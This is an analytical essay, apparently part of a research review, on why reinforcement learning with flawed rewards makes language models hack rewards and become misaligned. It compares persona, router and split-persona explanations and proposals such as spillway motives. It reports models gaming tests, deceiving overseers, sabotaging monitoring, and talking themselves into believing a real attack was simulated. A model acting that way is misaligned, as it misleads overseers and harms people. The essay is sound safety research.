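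Golechha and colleagues offer several reasons why their models might have changed less than Anthropic's. Open models may associate reward hacking with wrongdoing less strongly than Claude does. They may also have a weaker sense of who they are, making it harder to move from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". Both explanations fit the persona argument well. Golechha and colleagues also suggest that three flaws are easy to memorise, and that a larger variety would force a model to learn something more general. Yudelson and Ivanov's RL experiment counts against this last explanation, because their tasks had many different flaws and their models still showed almost no broader misalignment.

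### Did the documents supply the character?

One difficulty is that documents used to teach a model about hacks might also teach it about hackers. In the AISI experiment, training on the documents alone made the Assistant more misaligned in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120b, before RL had rewarded any cheating. The researchers had not written the documents to stress a link between hacking and bad behaviour. Anthropic's study reported no such increase from documents alone.

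This gives the persona hypothesis some support, because it shows again that text about AI systems can shape the Assistant, which is how pretraining is supposed to supply characters. But the character in such an experiment may come from the documents, so we can't conclude that ordinary pretraining would have supplied the same one. The runs with hints in the prompt avoid this problem. They too ended with more misalignment than their comparison models on some tests, although GPT-OSS 120b hardly changed.

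Post-training can also weaken the influence of such text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied the text about AI that models saw before post-training, then tested the finished models for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Post-training had removed most of the effect on these traits. Models that had seen text about misaligned AI showed signs of more psychopathy, but the results were inconclusive.

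### A villain or an exam candidate?

Rewarded cheating doesn't reliably produce a malicious character. Yudelson and Ivanov's result is one example, and Anthropic reported another in August 2026, as Bronson Schoen points out in a comment under *RL creates split personas*. An early version of Claude Opus 4.8, trained on a wide range of real reward hacks, pursued reward even when that involved harm and deception. But it showed no classic emergent misalignment and seemed aligned when nothing suggested it was being graded.

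Results like these would nearly refute the persona hypothesis if a villain were the only character available. But adding an unrequested security flaw and gaming a test suggest different kinds of people. Hardly anyone adds security flaws to a stranger's software out of eagerness to do well, whereas plenty of otherwise decent people have studied only what will be on the exam. We should expect someone who games tests to hide the cheating and resent the examiner, but not to want to harm humanity.

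The traits that spread fit a reward-hacker character fairly well. In the AISI experiment, answers to the open-ended questions that usually reveal a villainous character hardly changed, while disrupting monitoring and framing a colleague increased more. Framing a colleague is nastier than one would expect from someone trying to pass an exam, though a cheat who fears exposure might do it.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained GPT-4o and o3-mini to cheat on real coding problems. Both scored 0% on the main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. GPT-4o also made up more facts about events it couldn't know about. The toxic persona feature was more active in the GPT-4o trained to cheat than in models trained on honest work, but less active than in models trained on bad advice. When the researchers turned up individual features,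 one for characters who lie to one another was among those that increased deception most.

That is probably the best internal evidence for a reward-hacker character, but it is suggestive at most. A model that simply wanted reward would also benefit from deceiving its overseers, so finding deception hardly helps distinguish a character from a new goal.

A trait that accompanies test-gaming in people but earns a model nothing, such as boasting about scores or dreading results, would be stronger evidence of such a character. Marks and colleagues give examples of useless human traits in other settings. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. o3 itself has claimed to have run code on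 its own MacBook Pro. A grader might have rewarded that last claim if it made an answer more convincing, but it would be an odd claim for a system to invent if it had no human character to draw on. Nobody has yet looked systematically for such traits alongside reward-seeking.

Models like o3 might also lack a villainous character because they so often persuade themselves that their developers wanted the misaligned action. Schoen describes this as the model almost giving itself an inoculation prompt. If the model believes it was asked to cheat, a rewarded cheat is no longer evidence of bad character. This implies that models which excuse their cheating should end up better behaved elsewhere than models which cheat openly. The evidence from open models is mixed. Olmo 32B did become more misaligned when it reasoned openly about its cheats, but GPT-OSS repeatedly wrote "let's cheat" in Yudelson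 and Ivanov's experiment and stayed well behaved in other respects.

### Did the persona view predict this?

A mild character makes the hypothesis harder to refute. This strengthens Schoen's doubt about what the persona selection model would have predicted in advance about models that try to please graders. Broad misalignment would have fitted the view, and its absence also fits if supporters can choose the exam candidate as the character after seeing the results.

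The best reply is to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run. *RL creates split personas* notes in the comments that clever people are aware of graders too, for instance when they write an exam answer to earn marks. Some awareness of graders should therefore appear even in networks that have had no post-training. Open models make this prediction easy to test. A positive result would show that the materials for such a character exist, but not that RL used them.

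The author then proposes an experiment with a model that already thinks a lot about graders. Researchers would use RL to teach it an arbitrary rule, such as using very simple language whenever the user mentions a giraffe. They would then read its reasoning to see whether it claims that the grader wants simple language when giraffes are mentioned, or whether it has just learned what to do. In a second experiment, they would train in a behaviour that the model explains by referring to the grader, then ask it separately what the grader wants. If it named that behaviour, it would presumably have a working concept of what the grader wants in that situation.

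These tests are good for checking whether a single aim of pleasing graders lies behind many behaviours, but less useful for deciding whose aim it is. An anxious exam candidate and a reward-maximiser unlike any person would both have views about what the grader wants, so a positive answer would favour both equally over a collection of habits. The post doesn't claim otherwise, and it grants that the split-persona account doesn't really explain why models talk more about graders as RL goes on. It guesses, with about 30% confidence, that such talk is an all-purpose excuse, because "the grader would want me to do X" can justify almost anything that earns reward.

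Evidence from inside a model suggests that the idea of a grader can affect behaviour well beyond coding. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* describes experiments that push a model's internal activity towards the idea that a machine, or a person, is grading it. Pushing towards machine grading made the model more willing to seek power and cause harm in text-based games, and more misaligned in a corporate-espionage scenario, but it slightly improved the model's behaviour in a blackmail scenario. Most of these results would fit either a character who behaves worse when no human is looking or a learned association between automated grading and environments where any behaviour is allowed.

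### Choosing the character in advance

If training on flawed rewards tends to strengthen whichever score-seeking character is most available, developers could try to make a harmless one available. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes that the model start RL with a desire to score well on the current task, under the scoring its developers describe. When the model cheated, training would strengthen that desire instead of something more dangerous, such as a long-term desire for power. The name refers to a dam's spillway, which carries off floodwater by a safe route.

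The motive has to be easy to satisfy. Redwood Research compares it to the wish of a student who wants good grades but cares about meeting the marking criteria rather than the grade the school records. Developers could give the model this motive before RL, using invented documents, example reasoning or a description of its intended character. Once the model was in use, they would truthfully tell it that it will get full marks whatever it does. The motive would then give it no reason to cheat, and its other motives, ideally helpful ones, would guide its behaviour. This works only if the model believes what its developers tell it, which the late o3 checkpoint did not reliably do.

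Unlike an inoculation prompt, which has to influence the model throughout training, a spillway motive would already be part of the model's character. Because an inoculation prompt always permits cheating, RL may teach the model to cheat without attending to the prompt. Redwood Research thinks developers could use both methods, though they might interfere, because each would receive some of the reinforcement for cheating that was meant to go to the other.

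The drawbacks are serious. A model that treats score-seeking as acceptable may cheat earlier and more often in training. The score-seeking motive might also displace helpful ones, and later alignment training would then be hard to trust, since the model could give aligned answers just for the score. The model might be less able to use skills it learned for the score once scores no longer mattered. A single, flexible motive to score highly could also make a model better at scheming than a collection of reflexes would.

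The promise of full marks would also be an experiment, like spoiling the rat's food. If a model believed the promise and stopped cheating, it had been cheating for the score; if it kept cheating despite believing the promise, it was acting largely out of habit. When Redwood Research published the proposal, it had begun experiments on spillway motives but had no results. Even a clear success would show only that a character supplied on purpose can absorb the effects of RL, not whether ordinary pretraining had supplied one to o3.

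## Can reward be pursued without any one character that wants it?

The spillway proposal assumes that some character has to want the score, but this may be wrong. A network that can portray many characters might score highly by portraying a suitable one for each task, even if none of them cares about scores.

### From masked creature to neutral simulator

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about where an AI assistant's agency lies. They use "agency" to mean roughly having preferences about the future, reasoning about consequences, and acting to get the preferred outcome. The views differ mainly in how much agency they attribute to the network itself, apart from any character it portrays.

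On one extreme view, the model is a shoggoth, an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask. It could distort the Assistant for its own ends, as an actor playing Hamlet could have Hamlet call for higher pay for actors. But it needn't have anything like a human psychology, and in a sufficiently unfamiliar situation it might drop the mask completely. On the opposite view, the model is a neutral operating system that simulates the Assistant but, like the laws of physics, has no aims of its own. Post-training could still change such a system without giving it aims, for instance by adding a filter that keeps sexual content out of everything it writes.

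An older forum post, *Why do we assume there is a “real” shoggoth behind the LLM?*, accepts that the friendly mask isn't the whole system but doubts that a single coherent entity is behind it. It compares the search for one to a shell game in which the player wrongly assumes that the ball must be under one of the shells.

There could also be other characters between the network and the Assistant, such as one who only pretends to be the Assistant. Or the tendency to seek reward could be part of the plot. The network might be generating a story in which a decent Assistant gradually becomes corrupt, as the main character of *Breaking Bad* does. The Assistant would not be planning to become corrupt, and no other character would need to plan it.

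### The router

Between the two ends, Marks and colleagues place the router, a simple mechanism that post-training might create for choosing which character to portray. They illustrate it with an assistant trained to keep users engaged. The forum copy of the post by Marks and colleagues lists three things the network might learn to do:

- keep a stock of Assistant characters with different personalities and interests;
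- keep estimating how likely it is that the user is getting bored;
- switch characters when that probability gets high enough.

This is in effect a search for a character who holds the user's attention. It works even if every character only wants to talk about gardening or chess.

The other example is deception in which no character lies. A pretrained network can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the network to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to portray an Alice who lies, or it could portray Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob really doesn't know about them, and Alice is never asked. The user is still misled, but a developer who checked both characters for dishonesty would find none.

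A similar case for reward would be a network with three characters: a perfectionist who can't bear to see a failing test, a clerk who follows instructions exactly, and a charmer who enjoys making people feel good. RL could teach the network to use the perfectionist when tests determine the score, the clerk when a script checks the format, and the charmer when the judge favors warm answers. The system would score well in all three settings, but interviewing the characters would not reveal any pursuit of reward.

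Marks and colleagues think a router's agency would be limited. The router would be crude compared with the characters it chooses between. It might not work in situations very different from those in training, so developers could probably predict its "goal" from the training process. It also could act only through the characters, since one of them would always be speaking.

One commenter on their post asks why a router has to be crude, since there could be a continuum from a simple router to a full shoggoth, with more post-training producing more sophistication. According to the reply, the post was meant to describe only a few points on a spectrum. The commenter also suggests training a probe to detect an Assistant that lies, then checking whether the probe responds when a network swaps Alice for Bob. If it didn't, tests for deceptive characters would miss this kind of deception.

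Another commenter notes that researchers have found it very easy to train a network to change character on a cue, and strongly suspects that careless RL could build a router by accident.

### The coin toss again

If post-training had created only a router for the Assistant, we wouldn't expect it to affect what the model writes as the user. The coin-toss experiment roughly tests this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the user's words and favoured the side of the coin that gave the Assistant a task it likes. The version described earlier paired a liked task, a question about dice, with a disliked one, a request for a program to help poison a city's water. Marks and colleagues paired each of five liked tasks with each of five disliked ones, and swapped heads and tails, to get 50 versions. The preference held across them.

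The shoggoth view would explain this by saying that the network has its own preferences. The operating-system view can explain it as leakage of the Assistant's traits, in which case the preferences would still come from the Assistant. Marks and colleagues add a third possibility, that the network has learned to write stories in which things tend to go the way the Assistant would like. This comes closest to an aim that belongs to no one, since no character in the conversation controls the coin. One commenter thinks the experiment shows that alignment training gives the model an "authorial voice" that affects other characters as well as the Assistant.

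Other evidence is mixed. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as though the request were part of a programming notebook file, much as a pretrained network might, instead of writing the poem. Marks and colleagues see this as evidence against a strong shoggoth view, since a creature with its own aims should show some sign of them outside the chat format. But when a plain document began to give instructions for making a biological weapon, Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject, which a pure text predictor wouldn't do.

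The coin toss also gives no direct evidence about reward, because it revealed preferences between pleasant and unpleasant tasks. A more relevant version would make the coin decide whether a grader passes the Assistant's work, and compare a model before and after RL. If the late o3 checkpoint tended to write tosses that earned a pass and the early one didn't, a router for the Assistant's replies would be a poor explanation. Either a leaking character or a network with its own aim could explain the result.

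### Why alignment training might miss the problem

Jan Betley, first author of the 2025 study of insecure code, argues in *RL creates split personas* that heavy RL produces something close to a router, in that the model learns to adopt whichever persona is most likely to earn reward in each setting. Betley is quite confident that this is a sensible way to think about the problem but says it is far from proven, and the post contains no new experiments.

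The argument starts from the general and conditional lessons that a rewarded hack can teach. A toy calculation shows why training elsewhere might cancel only the general lesson. Write the log-odds that the model hacks in a given setting as

g + c(setting)

where g is the same everywhere and c is specific to the setting. At the start, g is −6 and every c is zero. Each round of rewarded hacking in coding tasks adds 0.1 to g and 0.1 to c(coding). Each round of alignment training in chat subtracts 0.1 from g and 0.1 from c(chat). These numbers are invented, but they give the following rates.

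| Stage | Hacking or similar misbehaviour in chat | Hacking in coding |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| After 60 rounds of rewarded hacking | 50% | 99.75% |
| After 60 rounds of alignment training in chat | under 0.001% | 50% |

The model now behaves better in chat than it did at the start, but it hacks in half of its coding tasks. In this example, another 60 rounds in chat would bring the hacking rate in coding back to 0.25%. In real training they probably wouldn't, because a model that hardly ever misbehaves in chat leaves almost nothing to correct.

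Betley concludes that no amount of alignment training may be enough to make a model reliably aligned while developers also train it in environments that reward misbehaviour, though he adds in a footnote that more alignment training probably makes the conditional misbehaviour harder to learn.

The best experimental support comes from Dubiński and colleagues. They trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Even after all 10,000, models could pass the standard tests for misalignment and still give misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues from coding. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes. The fish recipes, which made up 20% of the total, contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

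These models learned to do harm, not to seek reward, and they learned it by imitation rather than RL. So the experiments show that a network can keep a conditional lesson after losing the general one, but they don't show that RL on hackable tasks usually has this result. RL can also teach general lessons that last. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora et al., 2026) reports that RL aimed at beneficial traits improved behaviour well beyond the training domains, and that the improvement persisted under adversarial pressure. Betley's account can accommodate this if no other environment rewarded the opposite behaviour.

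### Beliefs that pay

A persona in Betley's sense includes beliefs as well as values, and RL can reinforce a belief whether or not it is true. *RL creates split personas* takes an example from Anthropic's report on a series of hacking incidents. During an evaluation task, Claude Mythos 5 noted that the action it was considering would be a real attack and "NOT okay" if it was on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation because it didn't recognise the authorities that vouched for the security of its connections, although those authorities were genuine.

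Betley suggests how training could produce this. Suppose that some training environments let a model attack the real internet, and that the attack earns reward and nothing penalises it. Suppose also that a model that concludes "this is a simulation" attacks and succeeds 80% of the time, while one that concludes "this is real" uses legitimate methods and succeeds 30% of the time. Those rates are the same whether or not the internet is real, so RL will favour the conclusion that it is a simulation, however strong the evidence against it.

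Such a model might give a sensible answer if someone asked whether an environment looked real, but it would decide that nothing there was real when given a task in the same environment. Betley notes that RL rewards consistency only where consistency is useful. Acting on whatever belief is most useful in each situation earns as much reward as holding true beliefs and acting on them well, and it may be easier for RL to find.

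A model like this needn't want reward. It may sincerely be trying to finish a task it believes is harmless. That belief became common because it led to reward, but the model has no record of that history and no reason to suspect it.

Betley also expects RL to reinforce excuses more than open defiance. A well-behaved model almost never writes that it is about to do something bad, so training has hardly any such statements to reinforce. It is much more likely to write that the user must want the hack, or that anything is allowed in a simulation. The stronger the good character is, the more the model should rely on excuses. Betley cites a study in which Claude repeatedly described itself as neutral while being very biased, whereas Qwen openly stated the goal it was following.

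### Is talk about graders an excuse?

Betley tentatively suggests that talk about graders might be one of these excuses. "The grader would want me to do X" is easier to reconcile with a good character than "X is right", because developers tell a model a lot about what is right and hardly anything about what its grader prefers.

Bronson Schoen, replying in the comments under *RL creates split personas*, partly agrees, accepting that models sometimes claim a grader rewards breaking an explicit rule, even when the claim makes no sense and they have already worked out correctly how the task will be graded. But Schoen says that reasoning about graders does seem to raise reward, at least by the end of training, even where there is no misbehaviour to excuse.

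If reasoning about the grader helps with honest work, the model is probably using it to find out what will score well. RL would then reinforce that reasoning because it is useful, and a model with the habit could also use it as an excuse when one was needed. A transcript that clearly shows the model thinking about the grader therefore doesn't rule out rationalising afterwards, or vice versa.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* is closer to Betley's view. It attributes much of current models' misbehaviour to "subconscious" drives and heuristics, combined with motivated reasoning, and doubts that the models are actively optimising for any such goal.

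### Addiction or a change of speaker?

The commenter who compares the effect of RL to addiction imagines one character rather than a set of personas. An addict is still the same person, so on this view the Assistant still exists while the model is cheating, and the Assistant makes up the excuses.

Another commenter objects that addicts seek something pleasant because of internal pressure, while a trained model is closer to avoiding something unpleasant because of external pressure. They compare this to the difference between taking drugs and being drugged. Betley likes the addiction comparison but points out that addicts usually know at some level that they are doing wrong and want to stop, which Betley doubts is true of language models. The first commenter replies that some awareness of wrongdoing could be what drives a model to justify itself, and that RL may then reward the successful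 justifications and make the model better at lying to itself.

One way to compare the two views is to interrupt a model while it is cheating. A commenter reports, from informal experience, that asking "are you doing what you should be doing?" tends to get a very honest answer even mid-hack. Betley's explanation is that the question is so unlike anything in the environments where hacking is rewarded that it brings out a different persona, one with no reason to lie. But an addict might also confess when asked, and so might a single reward-seeking character if it took the question as a sign that honesty would now be rewarded.

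Betley also guesses that the persona that answers may have been trained to admit mistakes, in which case it will sometimes confess to things the model never did. If the guess is right, it would be more informative, because an addict who remembered the last hour would have no obvious reason to confess to things he hadn't done.

Another commenter reports that when software shortens the record of a long session to save space, the model goes back to describing itself as it did at the start but keeps the priorities it developed during the session. If a proper experiment confirms this, a model's description of itself may not match its behaviour even within one setting, and interviewing the model would be a poor way to find out which persona was acting.

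### Looking for the switch inside a model

The steering experiments described in the last section were an attempt to find split personas in a model's internal activity. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* used Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model. The researchers found the direction in which to push the model's activity by averaging the difference in activity between the prompts in 270 pairs. In each pair, a script would grade the answer to one prompt and a person would grade the answer to the other.

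They also consider a simpler explanation than a change of persona: the model might just learn what will earn reward when it is pushed towards machine grading. That would explain shorter answers and more attempts to exploit a score, but not why the model became less agreeable in answers to ordinary questions or more often let a man die in a fictional scenario. There is no obvious reason for an automatic grader to reward either of those changes.

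The controls make this result look weaker. A commenter found that the researchers' direction mixed whether the grader is a machine or a person with whether it checks for an exact answer or judges overall quality. In a test of whether the model would leak confidential information, pushing the model along the researchers' direction changed the rate from 34% at one extreme to 92% at the other. When the commenter tried a random direction, the rate changed from 94% to 48%. Such a large effect from a random push suggests that this test is weak evidence about graders. In an early result on impossible coding tasks, the researchers also found more hacking when they pushed the model towards human grading, the opposite of what they expected.

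In the discussion under *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, one commenter asks whether models cheat because they think clearly about the grader or because RL has reinforced a "bag of misaligned heuristics". The researchers reply that, for Qwen, it is almost entirely the heuristics. On this view, the model has conditional personas that it doesn't know about, and no entity in it could be aware of the switching. The commenter thinks larger models are different, and cites the experiments that changed o3's beliefs about its grader.

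Another participant doubts that there is a "reward hacker persona" at all. They also ask what could refute an account that allows split personas, since its supporters can describe any difference in behavior between two settings as a split after the fact. Like the persona hypothesis, this account is testable only if its supporters make predictions in advance, in this case about which settings will bring out which persona.

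### Would a router have a goal?

Whether a router's tendency to get reward counts as a goal depends on how it chooses. A simple router would look up the answer. For each kind of setting, past training would have left it with a weight w for every character, and it would choose

the character c with the highest w(c, setting)

A more capable router would forecast, choosing

the character c with the highest E[reward | c, setting, beliefs about the grader]

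The two could behave identically throughout training. They would differ once the network learned something new about its grader, because that would change the forecast but not the weights.

The lookup router has a habit in which the response is a whole character instead of a lever press. It isn't disposed to do whatever it takes to get reward, so it fails the usual test for wanting something. Dennett might still say that the system as a whole wants reward, but only in settings similar enough to training for that to predict its behavior. The engagement router comes slightly closer to passing the test, because it monitors the user's boredom and reacts to it. But like the thermostat, it has only one way to act, so it would keep changing characters even if shorter answers would hold the user's attention better.

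A forecasting router comes much closer to having a goal, because it would combine an internal representation of expected reward with beliefs to decide what happens next. The goal would be new in that it would be located in the router rather than in any character, so this version of context-switching would be a form of the new-goal hypothesis. Such a router also requires more machinery than Marks and colleagues have in mind when they call a router simple.

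The grader gap is hard to explain with a lookup router alone. The late o3 checkpoint changed how it wrote quotation marks and loops to fit what it had read about its grader, and it is hard to see how choosing between a perfectionist and a charmer could produce that. The router could produce it by selecting a character who tries to please graders, but then one of the characters does want approval, and the router only accounts for when that character appears.

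That combination fits the o3 results fairly well. The grader's influence grew clearly on some kinds of task and hardly at all on others, as we would expect if a grader-pleasing character appeared only in certain settings. It also fits Anthropic's 2026 finding, according to a comment under *RL creates split personas*, that a model trained on many production hacks became strongly reward-seeking without emergent misalignment. But a single character who cares about scores only when being graded, or an aim at reward that stays inactive until the model thinks of a grader, would produce much the same pattern. Anthropic's finding is mainly evidence against a malicious persona and does little to distinguish the other possibilities.

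Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by checking whether a model's other traits change along with its response to the grader. For example, they could use invented documents to teach a model that graders of a certain kind of coding task now reward admitting failure. If the model began to admit failure but kept the same manner, opinions and sense of humour, the better explanation would be that it had a single aim and new information about how to achieve it. If those traits all changed too, it would look much more as though the documents had called up a different character.
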